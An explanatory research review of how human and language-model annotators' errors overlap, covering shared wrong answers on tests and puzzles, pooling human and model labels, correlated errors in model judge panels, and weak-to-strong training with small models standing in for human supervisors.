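Newer models have probably removed much of the human lead on indirect clues. The Dutch puzzles require a similar skill, because no single clue is meant to give away the answer. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the 2024 study, solved 56% of them, about the same as the people. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 89% less than two years later. This is only an indirect comparison, because the puzzles differ from the quiz in language and format, and the Dutch volunteers were not quiz experts. In the example, the change would be like raising the model's levels to 3 and 4. The model would still be relatively better at history, but it would have at least a 95%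 chance of answering each question correctly, leaving few misses for the person to catch.

### Questions that mislead both

People and models tend to miss different questions when one of them lacks a fact or a good way to search for the answer. They are more likely to miss the same question when both know enough to answer it but the wording misleads them.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (June 2026), a study of everyday cause and effect, reports that changing one word in a problem, so that a different answer became correct, could cause similar failures in people and models. Inattention does not fully explain the human errors, because people's accuracy was moderately consistent when they repeated questions they had missed. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems that a psychological theory predicts people will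 get wrong in particular ways. A larger share of errors matched these predictions in models that users rated more highly. Greater capability may therefore remove the errors that only models make before it removes the ones they share with people.

The strongest overlap on individual questions comes from a test of everyday explanations. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gave 120 people and eight models 160 short stories, each with a beginning, an ending and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. The correct explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the alternative is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

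People were right 82.5% of the time on the stories that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, so their error rate was about three times as high on the stories the model missed. After controlling for text length, Arthur found a correlation of 0.67 across all the stories between the share of models that answered correctly and the share of people who did. This is much higher than the correlations on the exams, although the models were also fairly accurate on the stories.

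Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories instead of recalling memorised answers. But people did no better than chance on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 missed, since guessing between two explanations would be right half the time. Some of these stories may have two reasonable explanations, or an answer key that marks the better one as wrong. The pairs of explanations were also selected with an older language model to be hard to tell apart, which could have favoured such stories. Based on the overall accuracies, DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 17 stories, so several new readers could judge each one without seeing the key.

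## Whether people and models choose the same wrong answers

Each of Arthur's stories offered only two explanations, so when a person and a model were both wrong, they had always chosen the same wrong answer. Exam questions with four options better test the idea behind misclassification agreement, which is that matching wrong answers point to a common cause. If a person and a model both guess on such a question and both miss it, they will pick the same wrong option only one time in three.

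Teachers can use this reasoning to decide what to teach again. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) measure how evenly a class spreads its wrong answers. If 16 of 20 students miss a question and all choose B, they probably share a misconception. If the 16 split evenly among four wrong options, they were probably guessing. In a standard mechanics test, on the questions with the most concentrated wrong answers, most of the students who erred chose the option that earlier interviews had linked to a known misconception.

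### Students' favourite wrong answers

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% of them answered correctly. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

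The researchers determined each model's choice in two ways. In the letter method, they gave the model the question with all four options and took the letter to which it assigned the highest probability. In the wording method, they gave it only the question and took the answer whose wording it found most probable. When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time by the letter method and 39% to 44% by the wording method. The probabilities they gave to the wrong options had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 with the students' choices by the letter method, but only 0.13 to 0.18 by the wording method. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter method works better because students also compare the options side by side.

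They also calculated an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose the model's wrong option divided by the share who chose the most common wrong option. In their example, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the wrong options B, C and D, respectively. A model that chooses B scores 1, and a model that chooses C scores 20/30, or 0.67. Average scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 with the letter method and from 0.65 to 0.69 with the wording method.

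These scores are less impressive than they look, because random guessing among the three wrong options in the example would average 0.72. It is fairer to compare a model with a student. In the example, 65% of students are wrong and 30% choose B, the most common wrong option, so a student who errs chooses B 46% of the time.

Liu and colleagues do not report for the whole set how often a student who answers wrongly picks the most common wrong option, but their results allow a rough estimate. The models' choices and alignment scores are consistent with a typical missed question on which, for every 100 students who choose the most common wrong option, about 67 choose the second and 16 the third. That would mean a student who answers wrongly picks the most common wrong option about 55% of the time. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some questions have one dominant wrong answer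 and others have several popular ones.

| | Picks the students' most common wrong option | Alignment score | Matches a random erring student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess among the wrong options | 33% | 0.61 | 33% |
| Models, wording method | 39–44% | 0.65–0.69 | 35–38% |
| Models, letter method | 49–59% | 0.73–0.80 | 40–44% |
| Another erring student | 55% | 0.81 | 44% |
| Model whose probabilities equal the students' shares | 100% | 1 | 55% |

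Under the letter method, a model that missed a question was nearly as likely as another student to share a student's wrong answer, but under the wording method it was only slightly more likely to do so than a guess.

The last row shows how far the models were from reproducing the behaviour of a whole class. Each model's choice was its most probable answer. If its probabilities had matched the share of students who chose each option, it would have picked the students' most common wrong answer every time it erred. The best model did so in 59% of its errors. Chance accounts for some of the gap, because a question that 50 students answered could have as few as three incorrect responses, and the most common wrong answer among so few may be the most common only by chance.

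When larger models answer incorrectly, they seem to choose the same wrong answers as students slightly more often than smaller models do. The rate was 51.6% for the smallest Qwen model and 59.3% for the largest. But these percentages cover different sets of questions, because the smallest model missed 1,781 and the largest only 435. The questions that the largest model missed may have an especially tempting wrong option, which would attract a small model too. Comparing the models only on questions they all missed would remove this problem.

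Mistakes in the answer key could also help explain the rise. Suppose the key was wrong for 32 questions (1% of the total), and the largest model and most students chose the truly correct option on all of them. These questions would raise the largest model's figure from 56% to 59% but barely change the smallest model's.

### Mistakes that students don't make

Models tend to choose different wrong answers from people when their mistakes have different causes. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models on 21 physics questions that had never been public. Each model answered every question 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 267 first-year students.

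Models gave at least one wrong answer in 20 combinations of model and question. In seven of these, the model's most frequent wrong option was also the students' most frequent wrong option, which is about the number expected from guessing. In nine of the 20, the model chose one particular wrong option in at least 40% of its attempts, and that option was never the students' most frequent wrong option.

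Most of these errors came from misreading drawings. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it, and the task is to compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat and from a bridge. About 84% of students answered correctly, while GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times. It misread the drone's direction but otherwise applied the physics correctly. The models Liu and colleagues tested read only text, so they could not make this kind of mistake.

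Asking models to imitate students does not reliably produce the students' mistakes either. Acquaye and colleagues simulated classrooms of students, which predicted well which mathematics questions real students would find hard. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of the questions. Chance is 33%, because a four-option question has three wrong options, though the researchers give it as 25%.

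Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, asked models which wrong option students choose most often. The models were right 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a random choice. When asked which option students choose least often, they did 15 percentage points worse than chance. They could identify some common mistakes but were poor at judging how students' errors are distributed.

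### Believable conclusions

People often accept a bad argument because they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This does not follow, and far fewer people accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found the same tendency in several models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises later studies that have found it in other forms of reasoning.

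Much of this research compares only groups of problems, so it can't show whether people and models err on the same ones. For example, a 2026 competition on these arguments measured the effect by differences in accuracy between groups of problems (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that models' errors fall into much the same categories as people's, but people and models could make a similar mix of errors on different tasks.

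Lampinen and colleagues compared individual problems. Even among problems of the same type, the ones people found harder tended to be harder for models too. The link was clear but weak, with test statistics that correspond to correlations of roughly 0.26 for arguments like those above and 0.12 for a simpler inference task.

Both tasks had only two possible answers. The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, has more, so it better tests whether wrong answers match. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The solver must choose the two cards that could prove the rule false. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions.

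Five of the six possible pairs of cards are wrong. Models chose the right pair more often than people did, and chose the wrong pair D and 3 less often. But they were more likely than people to choose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. People and models therefore tended to make different mistakes, although a simpler way of scoring the models' probabilities made the models' errors look more like people's in some cases.

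Newer models may resemble people less. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Formal logic allows the inference from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this inference, but the reasoning models nearly always accepted it. Ordinary models told to reason step by step were often closer to everyday judgement. The researchers themselves decided which answers counted as everyday judgement, so the study does not compare models with a sample of people.

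*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on 30 problems about classic biases and found that their answers leaned, on average, in the opposite direction to the human bias. The exception was anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini and McGregor, 2026) also found opposite errors, using well-known riddles altered so that the literal answer became correct. Models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, usually because they looked for a clever answer, while people did worse on the originals.

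These results do not rule out that strong models share errors with people. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, human-like fallacies made up a larger share of errors in higher-rated models.

### Everyday reasoning

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found a closer resemblance. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a missing word and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time, and Gemma 4 12B, the model that best predicted their accuracy, was right 61%.

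The 433 scenarios covered 11 kinds of situation, each in two versions, one asking for a cause and the other for an outcome. Across these 22 conditions, Gemma's performance and human accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. The link was much weaker among scenarios of the same kind. Across 42 models, human accuracy was only about 3 percentage points higher when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. Human accuracy had a standard deviation of 21 points.

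The researchers also report that in 15 of the 22 conditions, Gemma's answers tracked individual participants about as well as participants tracked themselves. The appendix shows that they actually compared Gemma with the average participant, not with the same person's repeated answers. In the other seven conditions, the average participant tracked individuals significantly better than Gemma did. But each person answered only 55 of the 433 scenarios, or two or three per condition, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in the 15 conditions where it found no significant one.

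In some scenarios, people clearly favored the wrong answer. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder, although guessing would have given 50%. Across 96 scenarios that differed only in such details, Gemma's answers correlated at 0.40 with people's. Some of these answers may not be mistakes, because a story that mentions stew and a stove usually implies that someone is heating the stew, which makes "warmer" a reasonable answer.

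### Why the errors might match

The researchers explain this as pattern matching. Both people and models respond to the whole situation, including details that should not matter, instead of working out its abstract structure.

To test this in models, the researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant details, such as whether Ali was near a painting or a mountain. Others responded to the relation that determined the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details reduced the model's similarity to people more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the heads that responded to the relation had a smaller effect than switching off random ones.

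This is good evidence that models' humanlike answers depend on specific details, but it does not show that people reason in the same way. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the drop in similarity to human answers may have come from general damage to the models.

The experiment also doesn't show where the patterns came from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy faulty reasoning from the human text they learn from. They also suggest that people and models may instead develop the same habits separately, because believable statements are usually true and expecting them helps both make good predictions.

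Models could well have copied some of their errors. Tufino and colleagues cite an early study in which a chatbot's wrong answers on a well-known physics test often matched common student misconceptions. The test had been public for decades, and teaching materials discuss many such mistakes. The results of Liu and colleagues fit either explanation, since test writers choose wrong options that will tempt students, and a model may choose those options for the same reasons.

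Lampinen and colleagues propose changing models' training data to see which of its features produce the errors. Researchers could, for example, remove discussions of one misconception from a model's training text. If the model still made the mistake, that would show it can do so without copying it. This matters for labelling because a model that only copies will share the mistakes people have written down, while one that shares people's habits could make the same errors as they do even on entirely new tasks.

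### Small models as imitations of people

Liu and colleagues suggest using small models to write plausible wrong options for tests. The smallest Qwen model chose the students' most common wrong answer on about 919 questions, compared with 258 for the largest, simply because it made more mistakes.

Liu and colleagues found that when Qwen 1.5B and Llama 8B answered incorrectly, 54% and 51% of the time they picked the wrong option that students chose most often. These two models got 59% and 61% of the questions right, close to the students' 60.5%, while the smallest model got 44%. The study did not measure whether the models missed the same questions as students.

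A single model is also a poor substitute for a class of students who make different mistakes. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading questions. Using different models was more useful than instructing models to answer at different levels of proficiency. A varied group of small models may imitate a class better than one model playing many students, but researchers would still need to compare the group's mistakes with those of real students.

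When a small model and a student both miss a question, they will choose different wrong options more than half the time. Two students would do so almost as often. A small model may therefore be adequate to stand in for typical human supervisors in an experiment, provided it misses the same items they do, but it would poorly predict any particular person's mistakes.

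## What combining human and model labels shows about their errors

Two annotators who err on different items can correct each other. Researchers can therefore study error overlap indirectly, by combining human and model labels and checking whether the combined labels are more accurate than either set alone.

Suppose a referee who is always right settles every disagreement between the person and the model in the 1,000-item example. The referee sees the 170 items on which they disagree but not the 830 on which they agree. The 90 joint errors are among those 830, so they remain, and the final accuracy is 91%. The table shows how final accuracy depends on the overlap in their errors when the person's accuracy stays at 80% and the model's at 85%.

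| Joint errors | Disagreements to settle | Accuracy after a perfect referee |
|---|---|---|
| 150, the most possible | 50 | 85% |
| 90, as in the example | 170 | 91% |
| 30, as expected by chance | 290 | 97% |
| 0 | 350 | 100% |

If the person is wrong on every item the model misses, the referee can't improve on the model. So if pooled labels are more accurate than the better annotator's, the two annotators' errors can't all be the same. The size of the gain also shows the minimum number of the model's errors that the person labeled correctly. If pooling beats the model by 3 points, the person must have been right on at least 30 of the model's 150 errors.

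We learn much less when pooling fails to improve accuracy, because a real pooling rule can't pick the correct label every time. Always choosing the model's label resolves 110 of the 170 disagreements correctly. Tossing a coin resolves only about 85 correctly and lowers overall accuracy to 82.5%. To beat the model, a pooling rule has to resolve more than 110 (about 65%) correctly, so it needs some indication of when the person is more likely to be right.

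### Early tests with crowd workers

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) pooled GPT-4's labels with those of 415 crowd workers. The task was to label 3,177 sentence segments from the abstracts of 200 scientific papers as background, purpose, method, finding or other. A biomedical expert supplied the gold labels, and the papers were too recent for GPT-4 to have seen them in training. The researchers designed two versions of the labelling page, collected 20 labels per segment from each version, and tried eight methods of combining the labels.

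GPT-4 alone was right on 83.6% of the segments, and the best combination of crowd labels on 81.5%. The researchers then added GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker. With labels from the more elaborate page, two of the eight methods for combining labels beat GPT-4 alone, reaching 87.5% and 87.0%. The larger gain means that at least one worker was right on each of at least 120 or so of the roughly 520 segments GPT-4 got wrong. Much of the benefit probably came from the findings category. GPT-4 missed about 22% of the findings, and the crowd was better at recognising them. GPT-4 was better at the other four categories.

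The other six methods used the same labels, with the same overlap in errors, and none of them beat GPT-4. No method beat GPT-4 with labels from the simpler page. The two successful methods estimate how reliable each worker is and give more weight to the better ones. This mattered because a simple majority vote of the workers was right less than half the time. Accuracy usually fell as the researchers added workers, probably because GPT-4's single label then counted for less.

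Li (2024), in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*, combined model and crowd labels on seven existing datasets, made up of one set of 800 inference items and six quizzes of 20 to 36 questions. Li concludes that adding labels from a good model, here GPT-3.5, improves crowd labels and also gives better results than the model alone. To show that the errors differ, however, the combined labels have to beat the better of the two sources. With the most successful combining method and three GPT-3.5 labels per item, they beat it on only two quizzes, by four questions on one and two on the other. They matched the better source on three datasets and did worse than GPT-3.5 on the remaining two.

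One of those two was a quiz on Chinese vocabulary, where GPT-3.5 alone scored 95.8% and the mixture scored 79.2%. Each question had 50 human labels, which outweighed the three from the model. When Li kept only five randomly chosen human labels per question, the mixture scored 95.7%. Adding labels from Vicuna, a weaker model, mostly didn't help, and on the inference items it lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 85.9%.

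### Whether people still improve on the model

Both studies used models from 2023, when GPT-4 and a well-run crowd were about equally accurate. Newer models make fewer errors for people to correct. On the Dutch word puzzles, GPT-4.1 missed about 82 of the 200, and an average person solved 31 of those. Always choosing the right answer when either the model or the person had it could therefore have raised the model's accuracy by about 15 points. GPT-5.6 Sol missed only 22 or 23, and the average person solved six or seven of those, so the possible gain was at most about 3 points. A real rule for combining answers would achieve only part of that gain.

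Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, captured some of the gain on a task much closer to supervising AI. Working at Google DeepMind, they took 1,918 sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked people and an AI rater whether each sentence was factually accurate. Other, more careful human raters provided the gold labels. The AI rater made 50 attempts at each sentence, each time searching the web, selecting evidence and giving a verdict. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed as its confidence.

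The 475 people, recruited online, could also search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five or six people per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater. The researchers then used the people's majority vote for the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI rater's verdict for the rest. The middle column of the table can be calculated from the published totals.

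| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | 92% | 87.7% |
| Majority of people | 71.3% | 82% | 80.6% |
| People on the low-confidence sentences, AI rater on the rest | 71.3% | 92% | 89.3% |

The combination beat both people and the AI rater because people were better on the sentences selected by confidence. Giving people 280 random sentences instead would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%. The gain of 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences, is probably slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI rater.

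A follow-up experiment measured the overlap directly. On the low-confidence sentences, individuals working without help were wrong on 28.7% of those the AI rater got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong. Joint errors were therefore about 18% more common than expected by chance. This is a much weaker link than in the 1,000-item example, where there were three times as many joint errors as expected. The 18% figure covers only sentences that were difficult for the AI rater, so the overlap across all 1,918 could be larger.

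AI assistance can make people's errors overlap more with the AI's. People who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted people on sentences it had judged correctly, but worse on those it had judged wrongly. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations also did better on the sentences it had judged correctly, and did no worse on the others. With this more limited help, people's majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

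In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Combining their ratings with the AI rater's was still more accurate than using either alone, at 90.3%. But the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI rater's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

Routing of this kind works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the same kind of confidence on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, by asking it hard science questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those. About 70% of its mistakes were this consistent, so a rule that sent only its uncertain answers to people would have missed them.

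### Panels made only of models

Researchers often pool several models instead, because extra model labels cost little. This works best when the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and questions with four options, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

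Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. Part of the link with accuracy may come from the questions, because a question that two strong models both miss is more likely to have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

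These shared errors distort the results when one model grades others against its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks the wrong answers it shares with them as correct. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much these shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the majority label as gold. The measure is the effective panel size, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's actual votes:

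effective panel size = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The formula follows from how averaging reduces variance. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average across k independent judges has variance v/k. If the judges' errors are correlated, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is what a smaller number of independent judges would give. The effective size is k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1.

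On the first dataset, r was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would help very little, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. The person and the model in the 1,000-item example have an error correlation of about 0.42, so together they are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

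All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a researcher without gold labels would not know which model was best, so a panel still protects against choosing a bad one.

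A panel can be more accurate than any of its members even when its effective size is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". These 21 judges had an effective size of only about 2.6 votes, but their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. The comparison favours the panel, though, because the researchers accepted the original label as correct on the 89% of items where the majority vote matched it, so the panel could not be marked wrong on those items.

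More sophisticated ways of combining the votes often fail too. The best-known method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, but it assumes that the judges' votes are independent once the correct answer is given. In Kohli's first dataset, it was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods with this assumption can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than a coin toss. In the paper's example, the judges sometimes lean towards the wrong answer together, and the method treats their agreement as strong evidence. A method that correctly accounted for the dependence between the judges' votes would make almost no errors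 with a large enough panel.

### Whether models share more errors with each other than with people

Kohli also estimated that a panel of ten people has an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8 votes, and suggests that only models have such strongly correlated errors. But the estimate makes people look more independent than they are. The gold label was the majority label from the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. This means the people could never all be wrong on an item, while the nine models could. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool instead of following the same people across items, which hides any habits that some of them share.

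Other studies allow a rough comparison. The table gives the correlation between two annotators' errors. The last three rows are calculated from published figures for each annotator's accuracy and how often both were wrong.

| Annotators | Task | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Inference, three datasets (Kohli) | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Two model judges | Product descriptions (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.36 |
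| Two student assistants | Dating survey (Hudde and Taflinger) | 0.36 |
| A person and a model | Dutch word puzzles (van Noord and Voors) | 0.18 to 0.27 |
| A person and an AI rater | Factual accuracy, low-confidence sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 0.10 |

In these studies, models share more errors with each other than with people. But the two student assistants' errors were as strongly correlated as the models', so people may also share more errors with each other than with models. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. The lowest value, for example, comes from sentences that were all difficult for the AI rater. Errors overlap partly because some sentences are harder than others, and leaving out the easy ones removes some of that overlap.

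Two models also appear to choose the same wrong answer more often than a model and a student do. On Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard, two models that both missed a four-option question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' data, a model and a student who both missed a question did so an estimated 40% to 44% of the time when the model saw all the options, about as often as two students did. Again, the two studies used different questions and models.

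Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong in Kohli's data, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the models' "wrong" label. Some of these items may therefore have two defensible labels. But human disagreement explained little of the overlap between models' errors. When Kohli randomly reassigned each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. If the models had erred together only because some items were harder for people, the correlation should have stayed much closer to 0.39. However, Kohli sorted the items into only three levels of disagreement, so difficulty could explain more than this suggests.

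A more direct answer would require several people and several models to label the same texts, with gold labels from someone else. The image-recognition studies used this kind of design, and people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with any model's.

If the pattern holds for text, adding a person to a panel would help more than adding another model. By Kohli's formula, a tenth model with the same average correlation would raise the effective size of a nine-model panel from 2.18 to 2.21. A person whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.2 with the models' errors would raise it to about 2.4 or 2.5. In a majority vote, that person would still rarely change the outcome, because the nine models would usually outvote them. Asking the person to decide the doubtful items, as Jain and colleagues did, makes better use of the fact that their errors differ from the models'.

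### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Developers also use models to find mistakes in existing human labels. Nahum and colleagues had experts review the labels that their four models disagreed with. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original was wrong over two thirds of the time. In one dialogue dataset, the models disagreed with 34% of the labels, and the experts found that 21% of all the labels were wrong.

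That 21% is a minimum, because the experts never examined the labels that the models accepted. In the 1,000-item example, a researcher using this method would estimate the person's error rate at 11% instead of 20%.

Scarinci and colleagues checked how many errors their search had missed. An automated process had produced the 12,726 original labels, and the panel's majority vote disputed 1,416 of them. Experts reviewed these and found 946 errors. An expert then examined 400 labels that the panel had accepted and found 12 errors. Allowing for how the researchers drew this sample, about 2.4% of the accepted labels, or roughly 270, were wrong. The search had therefore found nearly four fifths of the wrong labels.

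All 12 mistakes were on items where some judges disagreed with the majority, and the expert found none among the 100 items on which all 21 judges agreed. Unanimous judgments were much more reliable here than in Kohli's panel, possibly because checking a product description is easier than judging inference items chosen partly for human disagreement. The result also may not apply to human labels, because the mistakes people share with models could differ from those an automated process shares with them.

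### Why repeated checks may not help

Asking more judges to check the same label can make the result worse. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when one bias affects all the checks. In one example, annotators choose the better of two chatbot replies, and judges tend to favour the longer one. If the first annotator wrongly chose the longer reply, later judges may keep approving that choice because they share the same preference.

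Suppose that 80% of the original labels are right. An unbiased judge approves a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. On a fifth of the items, bias towards the existing label leads judges to approve it 73% of the time even when it is wrong.

If seven of ten judges approve a label, a method that ignores the bias and treats the checks as independent would be 99.5% sure that the label is right. Its confidence would approach 100% if approvals continued at this rate. Yang and colleagues prove that more checks push the method's confidence in a wrong label toward 100% whenever the bias is strong enough for judges to approve a wrong label more than half the time.

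A method that allows for the bias avoids this false certainty, but no number of checks can distinguish a right label without the bias from a wrong label with it, because both receive approval 73% of the time. In this example, the method's confidence that a label with this approval rate is right levels off at 94%, and about one in 17 of these labels is wrong.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a new label can help where rechecking the old one cannot. It adds information if the new annotator's bias, relative to their reliability otherwise, differs from the first annotator's. For example, if the first annotator favoured long replies, a person who judges the content could expose the resulting mistake. A model or person with the same preference for length might add nothing.

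In simulations with a high penalty for accepting a wrong label, accounting for the bias reduced the share of cases that ended with a wrong label, from 15.2% to 4.5% in one setting. The researchers generated these data from their own model of the bias and gave the method the correct parameter values. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate how strongly the bias affects each annotator, which requires at least a sample of labels from someone who does not share the bias.

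## Training strong models on model labels in place of human labels

A model trained on labels with undetected mistakes may learn the mistakes or ignore them. Researchers who study this usually take the labels from a small model instead of from people. Their results apply to human labels only if the trained model, called the student, would treat people's mistakes the same way it treats the small model's.

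### Small models as simulated supervisors

Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of people as the weak supervisor, and a much larger model as the student. They first fine-tuned the small model, or trained it further on examples of one task, using gold labels. The small model then labelled new items, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on its labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to do.

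Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of the items, the student is right on 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, for a score of 0.75. A student that reproduces all its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, scores 0.

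The models belonged to the GPT-4 family. On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three, this task is the closest to how developers train chatbots on human judgements.

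The measure is erratic when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's accuracy. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024), one small model supervised another on school mathematics problems. The supervisor solved 11.6% of them, the student 9.2%, and the ceiling was 12.6%. Because the ceiling was only one point above the supervisor, the student's 2.4-point shortfall against the supervisor gives a score of −2.4.

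Burns and colleagues warn that small models' errors may differ from those people will make when supervising very capable systems. They suggest checking the analogy between small models and human supervisors with real people, for example by having third graders label data for the strongest models.

### Which errors the student copies

On all three kinds of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so students and supervisors must have shared some errors. The students may not have copied these errors, since they might have missed the same hard items even if they had been trained on gold labels.

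How accuracy changed during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the text tasks, stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. Larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

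Models trained on another model's labels may pick up some kinds of error more readily than others. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines a model trained on a language model's labels to find and classify names in text. The language model had also made an error in 79% of the places where the trained model missed a name, but in only 55% of the places where the trained model gave a name the wrong type. Without a second model trained on gold labels, we can't tell how much of this overlap is copying and how much comes from names that are hard to spot.

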